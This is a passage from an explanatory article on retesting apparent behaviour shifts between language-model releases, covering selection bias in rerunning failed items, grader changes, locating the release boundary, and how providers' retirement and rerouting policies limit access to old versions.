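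Rerunning both versions on the items where only the new one failed is not enough if each version is better at different items. Suppose the old version passes half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, while the new version has the opposite pattern. Both average 80%. Items that the old version passed and the new one failed come mostly from the first half, so on a rerun the old version passes about 86% of them and the new one 74%. This 12-point difference is real for the chosen items but does not exist in the suite as a whole. New prompts modelled on those failures are likely to have the same bias.

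Chishti and colleagues built their 25 prompts by hand around failures they anticipated, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee coverage. To estimate the overall shift, an analyst needs prompts chosen without regard to how either version performed on them.

### What a retest cannot settle

New responses come from the same two trained models, so they can show that those models differ, but not how much of the difference is due to an unlucky training run. No number of new items can show that a five-point rise exceeds the ordinary variation between releases.

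The original grader may also be unavailable. For example, OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including their graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Scoring both versions with a new grader keeps the comparison fair, but that grader may use a different definition of the behaviour. If the shift then disappears, the analyst cannot tell whether the original finding was false or the new grader missed the behaviour. Scoring stored copies of the original responses with the new grader would help to distinguish these explanations.

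A retest can also confirm that a change happened without confirming when. If the analyst reruns only releases 4 and 8, a difference between them may have arisen at any of the four boundaries. To test the boundary after release 6, the analyst has to rerun releases 6 and 7. If the historical data leaves the boundaries after releases 5, 6 and 7 as possibilities, the analyst has to rerun all four releases from 5 to 8. Testing four metrics at three boundaries takes 12 tests, which raises the number of paired items needed per metric from about 650 to about 800.

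An analyst can first test whether the four releases differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares any number of models on the same items. With two models, it is equivalent to the paired t-test, because its test statistic is the square of the paired t-statistic. A significant result for four releases does not show which releases the change fell between. If a five-point rise came in three small steps, the overall test could detect it even though no comparison between consecutive releases did.

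### Whether the old version still answers

Outsiders can retest a release only while someone serves it. The main developers' policies differ.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Return an error | Claude Opus 3 on request, with no promise for other models |
| OpenAI | Usually at least six months, or three for specialised versions; previews may get two weeks | Refused by the standard API | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases |
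| Google, Gemini API | Varies | Sometimes go to a newer model | No general provision |
| Google Cloud | New users lose access a month before | Usually return an error | None |

In early December 2026, Anthropic serves six successive Opus releases: 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. An outsider can retest any of the five boundaries between them until 22 January 2027, when Opus 4.5 retires. Opus 4.1 retired in August, so the boundary before Opus 4.5 can no longer be retested on Anthropic's own platforms. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates and may keep a model longer.

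OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Outsiders therefore have less than a week left to compare the two through the standard API. OpenAI says it may shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons.

Automatic rerouting is worse than an error message because the test still runs. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An analyst who tried to compare the two models would be comparing 3.8 Flash with itself, and would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

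Rerouting can also make a model appear to change when it hasn't. In September, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, Google announced that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A retest that requests 2.5 Pro after that date therefore measures 3.8 Flash. On Google Cloud, Google says that requests for a retired model typically fail instead.

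An analyst can check whether the model offered as the old version has changed by rerunning some of the original items on it and scoring the stored and new responses with the same grader. A difference in scores much larger than the random variation between responses suggests that the service or its settings have changed. A shift caused by an unannounced infrastructure update is harder to retest, because the model's name stays the same and outsiders can no longer use the earlier configuration.

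Developers can test releases from further back if they keep the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This allows Anthropic to rerun an old release but gives outsiders no right to do so. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number of models.

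Outsiders can reserve unused items and collect the old version's responses to them before the developer retires it. They should store those responses without scoring them. If someone later suspects a shift, the analyst can send the same items to the new version and score both sets with one grader. The old responses will not have contributed to the suspicion, but the two sets will come from different dates, so a change in serving conditions could still affect the comparison.
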